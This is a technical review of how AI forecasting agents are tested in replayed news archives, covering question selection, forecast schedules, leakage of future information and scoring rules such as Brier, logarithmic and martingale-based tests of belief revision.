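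This approach is better for measuring whether an agent's probabilities are realistic, but its questions are all yes-or-no, so random guessing gets about half of them right. They also cover only events that someone anticipated. Questions from news reports can include unexpected events, such as a coup or an earthquake, which makes them useful for testing how agents respond to surprises.

### Taking questions from a prediction market

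Forecast-Dojo takes its 1,568 events from Polymarket instead of using newly written questions. People wrote the Polymarket questions before the outcomes were known, and the daily market prices provide a human forecast for comparison. Ye and colleagues set aside 1,338 of the events for training agents and use the 230 later ones for testing.

The test events were selected from 13,920 candidates from March to May 2026. Of these, 7,590 lasted at least eight days, and only 423 of those also traded steadily. A yes-or-no question, for instance, needed a daily volume of at least six trades and 200 shares on at least 80% of days. The trading requirement was by far the strictest filter, and it restricts the set to subjects that many people want to bet on.

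Another filter removed 45 of 423 events because their prices had been too close to certain or had moved too little. The filter depends on the outcome, which distorts the comparison with the market in two ways. It drops events on which the market was confidently right (at about 95% or more, on average) but has no equivalent rule for those on which it was confidently wrong, which makes the market look worse than it was. Among events whose prices moved only a little, it keeps those where the price of the right answer rose on balance, which makes the market look better. The overall distortion is probably small because the filter removed so few events.

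The final check tests whether the archive is adequate for each event. One model writes between 8 and 14 search queries, and another reads the 15 best articles to judge whether they would support an informed forecast two days before the event closes. The second model also looks for leaked outcomes. This check cut the set from 378 events to 230. Because the archive contains useful evidence for the remaining events, a poor forecast is easier to blame on the agent. But the check also removes cases in which evidence is scarce and a good forecaster should stay unsure, and agents will often face such cases in real use.

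The choice of questions greatly affects scores. GPT-5.5's top answer was right 57.7% of the time in Forecast-Dojo, when it had research tools but no notebook, and 24.8% of the time in FutureSim. One reason for the gap is that Forecast-Dojo lists the possible answers, so random guessing would be right 22.9% of the time. Both percentages are hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers chose the questions.

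### Deciding when the agent forecasts

Forecast-Dojo also fixes the dates on which every agent must forecast. Ye and colleagues set aside the last two days before an event closes, when reports may already reveal the result, and count the days that remain. The number of forecast dates is the square root of that count, rounded to a whole number and held between 3 and 10:

- With 8 days available, the square root is 2.8, which gives 3 dates.
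- With 30 days, it is 5.5 (5.48 before rounding), which gives 5 dates.
- With 150 days, it is 12.2, which the upper limit reduces to 10 dates.

The square root stops long events from dominating the results. If agents forecast every day, the 150-day event would count almost 19 times as much as the 8-day one. Under this schedule, it counts a little over three times as much.

The researchers choose the dates by dividing the available days into equal blocks, such as five blocks of six days for the 30-day event, and taking the highest-scoring day from each. The score is 70% market movement and 30% news volume, each as a fraction of its highest value for that event. A day with half the event's largest price movement and 80% of its peak news volume scores 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59. News volume counts all articles published that day, on any subject, so it may do little more than favour weekdays over weekends.

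The forecast schedule is sparse. All the test events fit within three months, and 163 of the 230 have only three forecast dates, so the agent can revise its forecast only twice for each of those events.

Fixed dates allow comparisons that are difficult when agents set their own pace. In the FutureSim experiment that gave all five agents the same starting forecasts, only 46 questions were revised at least once by every agent. Those are probably the questions with the most obvious news, so they are weak evidence of how agents handle subtler information. In Forecast-Dojo, all 12 models forecast the same events on the same dates, so Ye and colleagues could group the steps from one date to the next by how much new evidence had appeared. The Brier score improved by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of steps with the most new evidence, and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

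But with a fixed schedule, the agent doesn't have to choose which question to think about or when, and the schedule favours days when the market has just moved. An agent that would have ignored the Nepal question throughout February gets full credit for revising its answer when prompted. FutureSim gives no such prompt, so it also tests attention, meaning whether the agent returns to the right question at the right time.

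Agents given the same date and archive may still read different articles. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 137 searches and other research calls per forecast, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 23. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) removes this difference. It recorded what four commercial search services returned for each question every two days while the question was open, then replayed those results in order. The agent had to make one forecast from each batch without searching for itself. Switching to another service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models tested. This is strong evidence that a comparison of models can end up measuring what they happened to read. However, ForecastGym can't test whether an agent knows what to look for.

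In the simplest design, an agent makes one forecast per question. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) normally sets the simulated date halfway through each question's forecast period. Moving the date from early in the period to the day before resolution raised the three tested models' accuracy from about 62–65% to 77–80%. This shows that later evidence helps, but the agents made each forecast independently, so they never had to revise an earlier one.

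| Test world | When the agent forecasts | Who finds the evidence | What stays the same for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSim | Whenever it chooses | The agent | Questions and archive |
| Forecast-Dojo | On 3 to 10 fixed dates per event | The agent | Questions, archive and dates |
| ForecastGym | Every two days | The researchers, in advance | Questions, dates and search results |
| WorldReasoner | Once per question | The agent | Questions, archive and date |

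To find out which model interprets news best, researchers should fix the dates and ideally the evidence too. If they want to know whether an agent can manage hundreds of open questions by itself, they have to let it set its own pace and be careful about how much the harness helps. Goel and colleagues' improved harness includes instructions to start with the questions that resolve the next day and to leave a forecast unchanged unless the agent finds new evidence. That is good advice, but agents that follow it no longer make some of the decisions that agent-set pacing is supposed to test.

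Asking the same questions in the full simulation and separately gives an estimate of how much accuracy the agent loses by managing its own time. GPT 5.5's accuracy was 24.8% in the full simulation and 31.2% when it was asked each question separately, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. Inattention may not explain the whole difference, because in the separate runs the agent also had no earlier forecasts to stick to.

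## Keeping the agent from seeing the future

A replay tests forecasting only if no information from after the simulated date reaches the agent. Researchers call it leakage when such information gets through, which can happen even when every search is limited to the right dates.

Goel and colleagues ran into this problem while testing Brave, a commercial search service with a date filter. One question asked which country the silver medallist in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics would represent. On the simulated date of 30 January, the agent searched for the favourites and the silver medallist's country, limiting the results to 1–30 January. Brave returned a page from an Olympics fan wiki, dated 9 January. Its preview text gave the date of the race, 8 February, and the names of all three medallists, with Emma Aicher of Germany taking silver. The agent could learn the answer without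 opening the page. Presumably someone created the page before the Games and added the results later, without the listed date changing. Goel and colleagues therefore switched to a frozen archive.

### Leaks through search

Such leaks are common. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question they collected roughly 100 pages that should have predated it, and a language model graded how much each page gave away. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Counting strong hints as well, the figures were 71% and 81%. (The model's grades matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.)

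Later text gets past a date filter in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A "related articles" box beside a 2016 article mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own timestamp wouldn't have caught this. Missing information can also reveal what happened later. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 contained no war, which gave away the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

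Pages with older dates leak more because they have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions, using a Brier score, on which always answering 50% gives 0.25. A model scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 with the leaky pages. The researchers chose these questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

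A search engine can also leak later information through its ranking, even if every page it returns is old, because today's ranking algorithms can reflect which old pages turned out to matter. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, an association that dates from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. This kind of leak is hard to prove because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018.

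### Leaks through the question

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody could have confirmed that answer yet. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

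The details in a question written from a news report can reveal the answer. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. FutureSim's listed resolution dates also reveal a little in this way.

### What the model already remembers

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, but a model may have later information. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. The harness can also reveal later events. The standing instructions for Anthropic's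 Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can inflate an agent's score. Suppose that, without the memory, an agent would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a half-remembered headline moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that a memory that moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, which is three quarters when *w* is 0.5.

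They tested this by training two copies of a model on news-style documents that were the same except that the first copy's stated the outcomes and the second's left them out. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The gain was largest on the questions that the second copy got most wrong, although the rule overestimated the gain on those questions.

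Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions, telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions they had probably seen answered in training than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap, and only 33% on politics. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no references to later events. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect leakage.

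The later questions may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the models were using what they had been told to ignore.

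### FutureSim's defences and their gaps

FutureSim keeps the agent off the live web. The agent can open only the dated folders of articles up to the simulated day, and the search tool applies the same limit, whatever end date the agent requests. The tool matches passages by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that software can compare. That model finished training in mid-2025, so it can't have learned which stories would matter in 2026. However, an older embedding model may find fewer relevant passages, and using one doesn't remove any later information from the articles themselves.

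The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and its only outside connection is to the company that supplies the model. Goel and colleagues also disabled the harness's web-search tools and page-download commands. Evaluators should recheck that these are disabled whenever a harness changes, because a search tool that runs on the supplier's servers could use the open connection. The file of questions and forecasts is read-only, and the agent can't see the environment's code, the dataset or the files from other runs. These restrictions stop it from looking up answers or altering its record, but they can't remove anything from the model's memory.

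The largest gap is probably in how articles are dated. A crawled copy is fixed, but the page may have changed between publication and the crawl. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 1 March and adds the result of a vote on 4 March, and a crawler copies the page on 5 March. An archive that uses the publication date will show the agent the result three days early. Forecast-Dojo dates most of its articles by the publisher's stated publication date, so it has this risk. FutureSim also records publication dates, so it could have the same problem. Using the crawl date for every article would be safer, since a copy can't contain anything written after it was made, but some news would then reach the agent late.

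Forecast-Dojo's two-day gap before an event closes gives some protection against leaked outcomes. The model that Ye and colleagues use to check for leaks gives less, because it reads only 15 articles per event and isn't given the true answer. It could easily miss a leak that an agent making over 100 research calls would find.

An archive without leaks can still contain other people's forecasts, such as articles quoting betting odds. It is fair for an agent to use these forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues point out that claiming the agent matches human forecasters is then partly circular. They suggest measuring how much the agent improves on the human forecast, which would make it safe to show the agent the odds.

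### Filtering the live web instead

A frozen archive is much smaller than the web an agent would use in practice. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the live web and uses language models to filter it. Each time the agent searches or opens a page, a second model receives the question, the simulated date, the true answer and the retrieved text. This model blocks any text that reveals the answer or carries a later date.

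Five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 on 61 past questions with unrestricted web access, and 25 to 37 points lower with the filter on. One question asked for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs without the filter, and answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with it.

Chai and colleagues checked 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages by hand, without knowing what the filter had decided. The filter missed 2 of the 26 leaks in the search outputs and none of the 41 in the pages. One of the missed leaks was a search result labelled April 2019 whose preview text gave away the answer by naming *Hoppers* as the top film at the box office in March 2026.

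Agents search many times, so even two misses in 150 outputs can expose them to leaks. If misses were independent, an agent that received 50 such outputs would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leak. The true risk is uncertain because the estimate rests on only two misses and leaks probably cluster on certain questions.

The filter also blocks too much. About a quarter of the pages it blocked were safe, including a *Variety* article, published before the Oscar nominations, that correctly predicted *Bugonia* would be nominated. Chai and colleagues accept this because a missed leak ends the forecasting task, while an agent that loses one good source can usually find another by searching more.

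That underestimates the problem, because the filter has access to the answer. It is more likely to block correct predictions than incorrect ones, so the remaining evidence may favor the wrong answer. The agent also sees an "access restricted" message when the filter blocks a page, so a clever agent might learn something from which pages are blocked.

Across 11 runs, scores with the filter on had a correlation of 0.92 with scores from a live contest. But those runs covered only five methods, four of them built on GPT-5.4, and one week of the contest. The filtered web is useful for developing agents quickly, but a frozen archive is better for comparing them, because every agent searches the same collection and no filter with access to the answers controls what it can read.

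### How a test ages

FutureSim's questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. GPT 5.5's stated cutoff is 1 December 2025, before any of them resolve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff is 16 February 2026, so its training data may contain the answers to all the January questions and about half of the February ones. A model with an April cutoff might have been trained on every answer.

Forecast-Dojo's test period begins on 1 March, only 13 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the cutoff and the test, or using only events from after the model's release. The release date is the only firm limit on what the model's weights can contain. The stricter rule of using only post-release events would also exclude Claude Opus 4.8, another model in Forecast-Dojo, which has a January cutoff but came out in May. But under that rule, researchers would have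 to wait months after each release for enough events to test the model on.

New test periods also help because many outcomes within one period depend on the same few events. Before the 2024 US election, an agent could have assumed that one candidate would win and based all its forecasts for 2025 on that guess. It would have had a good chance of ranking first, ahead of an agent that allowed for both results. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using several periods with different starting dates. They also warn that questions from prediction markets over-represent subjects such as sport and cryptocurrency. They argue that these flaws make published scores hard to trust, but don't claim to have shown that fixing them would lower any score.

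### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest way to check whether models remember outcomes is to ask for forecasts without any tools. In Forecast-Dojo, the models' average Brier score without tools stayed near 0.769 from the start of an event to the end, almost the same as the score from assigning every outcome equal probability (0.771). The level of the score matters more than its steadiness, since a model that remembered the outcome would do equally well on every date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one of the latest cutoffs, did best without tools, at 0.650. That could reflect memory, fresher background knowledge or better judgement.

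To test whether a model has already seen the answers, an evaluator should also put the same questions to a model that can't know them and see whether the first does better. Chance is too low a baseline, because even a model that can't know the answers may beat it. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter had been above 2%. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. Arunkumar and colleagues advise against tests that try to detect whether a model saw a particular text, because in their data these mostly picked up the text's age and type.

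Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff is also an unreliable test for leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more knowledge of the world close to their cutoff, and the resulting difference in scores looks the same as leakage. A sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually.

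Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5 at December 2025 by comparing it with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.057 to 0.124. They found no significant drop when they compared it with other companies' models. If the first result is right, testing GPT-5.5 on events from autumn 2025 would be a mistake, but the result is mildly reassuring for FutureSim, whose questions all resolve after the model's knowledge seems to end.

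Evaluators should also look for jumps in an agent's confidence before the news comes out. An agent that read the Olympics page would probably have become nearly certain of Germany nine days before the race. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 sometimes changed its forecast before Polymarket's odds moved, including on the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff. Either good forecasting or a leak could explain this, so someone needs to read what the agent retrieved just before each change.

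A wider audit would search everything the agent received for the true answer and for dates later than the simulated day. The auditor would have to judge each match in context, since Balendra Shah's name could properly appear in December as a candidate. The audit should also include a random sample of other passages, because a leak that moves a forecast from 40% to 55% won't show up as a jump.

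## Scoring a forecast that changes over time

A FutureSim run records every forecast the agent made and its date, along with the true answers. The two main metrics, accuracy and the Brier skill score, don't show when the agent reached its final view or whether its revisions made sense, so an evaluator needs other measures for those.

### From the top answer to all the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on the agent's top answer. GPT 5.5's forecast for Nepal, which gave Balendra Shah a probability of 0.34, counts as correct, just as it would have at 0.99. A question without a forecast counts as wrong.

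The Brier skill score uses all the probabilities. For each answer, take the gap between the agent's probability and the ideal one, which is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other. Square the gaps, add them up and subtract the total from 1:

score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − 1[o = y])²

Here *y* is the true answer, *o* runs over the answers the agent named plus *y*, and p(o) is the agent's probability for *o*. The term 1[o = y] equals 1 when *o* is the true answer and 0 otherwise. If the agent didn't name the true answer, p(y) is 0.

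Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up forecasts for the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. One gives the Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10. Its squared gaps are 0.2025, 0.0625 and 0.01, so it scores 0.725. The other gives the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, the Seahawks 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10. Its squared gaps add up to 1.075, so it scores −0.075 even though it includes the winner.

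Multiplying out the squares gives a shorter version of the formula:

score = 2p(y) − Σ p(o)²

The sum is now subtracted from the score whatever the outcome. It is 0.375 for both Super Bowl forecasts, so the 0.8 difference between their scores is twice the difference in the probability they gave the Seahawks. The sum for GPT 5.5's Nepal forecast is 0.171. That forecast scored 0.509 because the answer was Shah. It would have scored 0.069 if the answer had been Sushila Karki, and −0.171 if it had been someone the agent hadn't named.

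The usual skill score compares a forecaster's error with that of a baseline such as the historical average, so 0 means no better than the baseline. FutureSim's baseline is an empty forecast, so an agent that makes no forecast scores 0. This baseline is easy to beat when the possible answers are known. Giving 50% to each side of a yes-or-no question takes no knowledge and earns 0.5. More generally, equal probabilities on *K* answers that include the right one earn 1/*K*. In FutureSim, though, the agent first has to think of the right answer.

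Forecast-Dojo reports the sum of the squared gaps without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of an event's *K* possible outcomes scores 1 − 1/*K*. This averages 0.771 over Forecast-Dojo's events, which corresponds to 0.229 on FutureSim's scale.

| Forecast | FutureSim's score (higher is better) | Forecast-Dojo's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the right answer | 1 | 0 |
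| Equal probabilities on all *K* possible answers | 1/*K* | 1 − 1/*K* |
| No usable forecast | 0 | 1 − 1/*K* |
| Everything on one wrong answer | −1 | 2 |

The two tests also differ in whether a forecast's probabilities must add up to 1. A FutureSim agent can leave some probability unassigned, as GPT 5.5 did with 0.23 on the Nepal question. Ye and colleagues rescale each forecast to add up to 1 and replace an unusable forecast with equal probabilities. This replacement can affect comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when it could keep a notebook, but its failure rate also fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. On the questions where it gave usable forecasts in both conditions, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook. The notebook seems to have helped the agent submit valid forecasts, with little effect on their quality.

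### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. To see that FutureSim's rule is proper, write π(o) for the agent's real belief in answer *o*, and ‖p‖² for the sum of its squared reported probabilities. If the answer turns out to be *o*, the agent scores 2p(o) − ‖p‖². If it is something the agent didn't name, the agent scores −‖p‖². Weighting each case by how likely the agent thinks it is gives

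expected score = 2 Σ π(o)p(o) − ‖p‖² = ‖π‖² − ‖p − π‖²

The first term on the right depends only on what the agent believes. The second is the squared distance between its report and its beliefs, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Any misreporting therefore lowers the expected score.

Suppose an agent gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it reports all three, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If it reports only the first, at 0.5, it loses 0.09 + 0.04 and its expected score is 0.25. If it exaggerates by giving the first a probability of 1, it loses 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 and its expected score is 0, the same as for no forecast.

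FutureSim's limit of five answers weakens this slightly. An agent that considers twenty candidates equally likely can name only five of them, so its expected score is 0.0125 instead of 0.05. The loss is small, and the agent still does best by reporting its real probabilities for the five it names.

Under this formula, an honest agent whose beliefs match how often things happen has an expected score of ‖π‖², which can't be negative however hard the questions are. Ignorance alone would only bring an agent's average down towards zero. If the average over many questions is clearly below zero, as it was for the open-weight models in their standard harnesses, the agent is giving wrong answers too much probability. With a single named answer, the expected score turns negative once the agent reports more than twice the true probability, such as 60% for something that happens a quarter of the time.

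### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The same formula covers calibration if π stands for how often each answer turns out to be right among similar forecasts. The distance term is then the penalty for poor calibration, and ‖π‖² is the reward for telling likely answers from unlikely ones. A perfectly calibrated agent can still score poorly. For example, an agent that names one answer per question, always at 25%, and is right a quarter of the time scores only 0.0625 per question.

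To measure calibration directly, an evaluator can sort forecasts into groups by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its forecasts that came true. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which Forecast-Dojo can also report.

Goel and colleagues use a different statistic to call GPT 5.5 significantly overconfident. Among its wrong final forecasts, 27.4% gave the top answer a probability of at least 0.5. This alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a calibrated agent is also wrong on half of the answers it calls 50% likely. A fairer check includes the correct forecasts. GPT 5.5 was wrong on about 75% of questions, so confident mistakes, those with a probability of at least 0.5, made up about 21% of all its forecasts. Even if it was equally confident in all of the roughly 25% it got right, at most about 55% of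 its confident answers were correct. Its average stated probability for those answers was probably higher than 55%, since a third of the confident mistakes were at 0.75 or above. Some overconfidence is therefore likely, but the published figures don't show how much.

### Credit for being right early

FutureSim's headline scores use the last forecast before each question resolves, so an agent gets the same credit whether it found the answer in January or the day before the question resolved. Goel and colleagues also define a time-weighted score. For each question, it averages the daily Brier skill score of the agent's current forecast over the days the question is open, counting days before the first forecast as 0. It then adds up these averages across all questions and multiplies the total by 100.

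Suppose a question is open for ten days. One agent makes no forecast for four days, holds a poor one that scores −0.1 for two days, and then holds a good one that scores 0.7 for the last four. Its average daily score is (0 − 0.2 + 2.8) / 10 = 0.26. Another agent submits the same good forecast only on the tenth day, so its average is 0.07. Both agents get the same headline score because they both end on 0.7.

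Time weighting keeps the rule proper. The agent scores best by reporting what it believes each day, so it gains nothing by holding back a forecast or exaggerating early. Dividing by the number of days a question is open gives every question the same total weight, so a day's delay worsens the score ten times as much on a question open for 8 days as on one open for 80.

An agent that reacts quickly can still get a low time-weighted score. If the decisive news came out on the tenth day, the agent that scored 0.07 may have reacted at once. The score is therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same questions than as a standalone measure of speed.

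FutureSim's prompt tells agents to maximise the time-weighted score, but Goel and colleagues rank them mainly by final accuracy and the Brier skill score. Honest probabilities are best under either approach, but the best time to do research differs. An agent that follows the prompt should research long-running questions at the start, while one aiming only for the headline score could leave each question until its last day.

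The researchers' daily graphs show the average score of all open forecasts, measured against answers that nobody in the simulation knows yet. The graphs are a good way to see when an agent improved, but the agent must not see them while it's working. Otherwise it could change one forecast, check whether the average rose, and work out the answer.

### Comparing agents with each other and with the market

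Hard questions lower everyone's score. In runs with several agents, Goel and colleagues correct for this with a peer score, which is the agent's score on a given day minus the average score of the other agents forecasting the same question. They weight it by time in the same way. If three agents score 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their peer scores are 0.45, 0 and −0.45. Peer scores depend on which other agents take part, so a positive one may only mean that the others forecast poorly.

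The peer score rewards copying the average forecast, so drifting towards the crowd is a sensible response to it. Goel and colleagues say that the score encourages distinct forecasts, and they seem surprised that their three copies of one model drifted towards agreement. Suppose two agents forecast a yes-or-no question, one giving "yes" 80% and the other 20%. Whatever happens, one scores 0.92 and the other −0.28, for an average of 0.32. A third agent that knows nothing about the question can submit the midpoint, 50%, and score 0.5, which guarantees it a peer score of 0.18, its margin over that average. Under a squared-error rule, the average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. An agent with real information can still do better than the midpoint.

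Forecast-Dojo compares agents with market prices using Information-α, the natural logarithm of the agent's probability for the true answer minus the logarithm of the market's. A positive score means the agent gave the true answer a higher probability than the market did. If an agent gave the true answer 34% on a day when the market gave it 50%, the agent would score ln(0.34/0.50), or about −0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average in Ye and colleagues' results, −0.104, which means it typically gave the true answer about 90% as much probability as the market did.

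The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Cutting the true answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% worsens the logarithmic score by 2.3 and the Brier score by only about 0.02. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so that one disastrous forecast can't dominate the average. Evaluators who worry about an agent ruling out events that then happen should look at both scores.

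An agent may forecast worse than the market even if it reasons well, because traders may know things that aren't in the archive. Beating the market consistently would be impressive, provided that no later information had leaked to the agent.

### Whether the revisions make sense

All the scores so far mix what an agent knows with how well it revises its forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a way to examine the revisions without judging what each piece of news should have meant. The method starts from the fact that rational forecasters become more certain, on average, as they change their minds.

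If an agent gives Shah a 40% chance today but expects to give him 60% next week, it already has reason to say 60%. A rational agent's probability can therefore jump sharply, but the agent can't know the direction in advance. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

For a yes-or-no question, write π for today's probability and π′ for tomorrow's. Define movement as the squared change, (π′ − π)². Define uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. A little algebra gives

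movement − fall in uncertainty = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A rational agent's π′ equals π on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, both for one day and for the whole life of a question. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

For a question that starts at 0.3, that total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An agent that learns nothing until the result comes out has the same average. Three times in ten, its forecast jumps from 0.3 to 1, a squared movement of 0.49. The other seven times, it drops to 0, a squared movement of 0.09. The average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

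Another agent might go from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and finally 1. Its movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.59, nearly three times the expected amount. This doesn't prove the agent is irrational, because the perfectly rational agent in the previous example still had a movement of 0.49 three times in ten. Since a rational agent's movement can't be negative and averages 0.21, the average only tells us that it would reach 0.59 at most 36% of the time. In an earlier draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a tighter limit for large movements. By that limit, a single path starting at 0.3 would need a total movement of about 2.5, equivalent to ten swings of 50 percentage points, to count as evidence of irrationality at the usual 5% level.

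A single forecast path can't prove that an agent reacts too little, no matter how small its movements are. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises their chances slightly, so if they win, a rational forecaster will have moved from doubt to certainty in tiny steps. Questions about whether a leader will still be in office next month often work this way.

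Averaging over many questions cancels out this luck. The evaluator divides the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. A rational agent's ratio should be close to 1, while a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 15 resolved questions that start at 30%. FutureSim has far more questions than that, though they aren't all independent.

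Over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014 failed this test, moving their forecasts 20% more than they should have. That seems to conflict with the finding by Atanasov and colleagues that slightly larger steps would have improved the typical forecaster's score. Both can be true if people move their forecasts too much on minor news and too little on major news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. These opposite errors could cancel out and produce a ratio of 1, so an evaluator should calculate the ratio separately for days with minor and major news.

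A more serious problem for studying adaptation is that an agent can pass the test without ever reading the news. If its first forecasts are calibrated and it leaves them alone until the answers arrive, its movement will match its initial uncertainty, as in the example of the agent that waits for the result. The test also can't detect errors in updates that start from exactly 50%, because 2π − 1 is then zero. It can show that an agent revises badly, but not that the agent noticed what it should have, so the evaluator still needs the Brier score.

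Random variation in an agent's answers adds excess movement. If the reported probability varies around the agent's underlying view with standard deviation σ, each step adds 2σ². For an agent that makes a fresh forecast every day for 80 days, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, this adds 80 × 2 × 0.0025 = 0.4, almost twice the total movement expected for a question that starts at 0.3. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random changes may be a fault in the forecaster and not just measurement error. That's reasonable for an agent whose users act on the numbers, but random variation is a different fault from overreacting to news. To separate the two, an evaluator can repeat the same day's forecast several times to estimate σ, then subtract 2σ² for each step.

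For questions with several possible answers, the evaluator adds up movement and uncertainty over all of them. This is difficult in FutureSim because agents can name new answers later. GPT 5.5 left 0.23 of its Nepal forecast for people it hadn't named, so the probability of any one of them wasn't necessarily zero. If it later named one of them at 0.10, the evaluator couldn't tell how much that person's probability had changed. The test works best on the probability of a single answer that the agent named from the start.

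FutureSim also measures the size of an update with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. This describes a single revision reasonably well, but it can't replace squared movement in this test because a rational agent can accumulate almost any amount of absolute change through many tiny steps.

### What the tests of revision show about language models

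Researchers have applied this kind of test to language models, with conflicting results. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the change in belief against the starting belief. A rational model should have a slope of about zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model is becoming more entrenched. With a slope of 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 0.8 will be, on average, 0.06 higher than the change in one that starts at 0.2.

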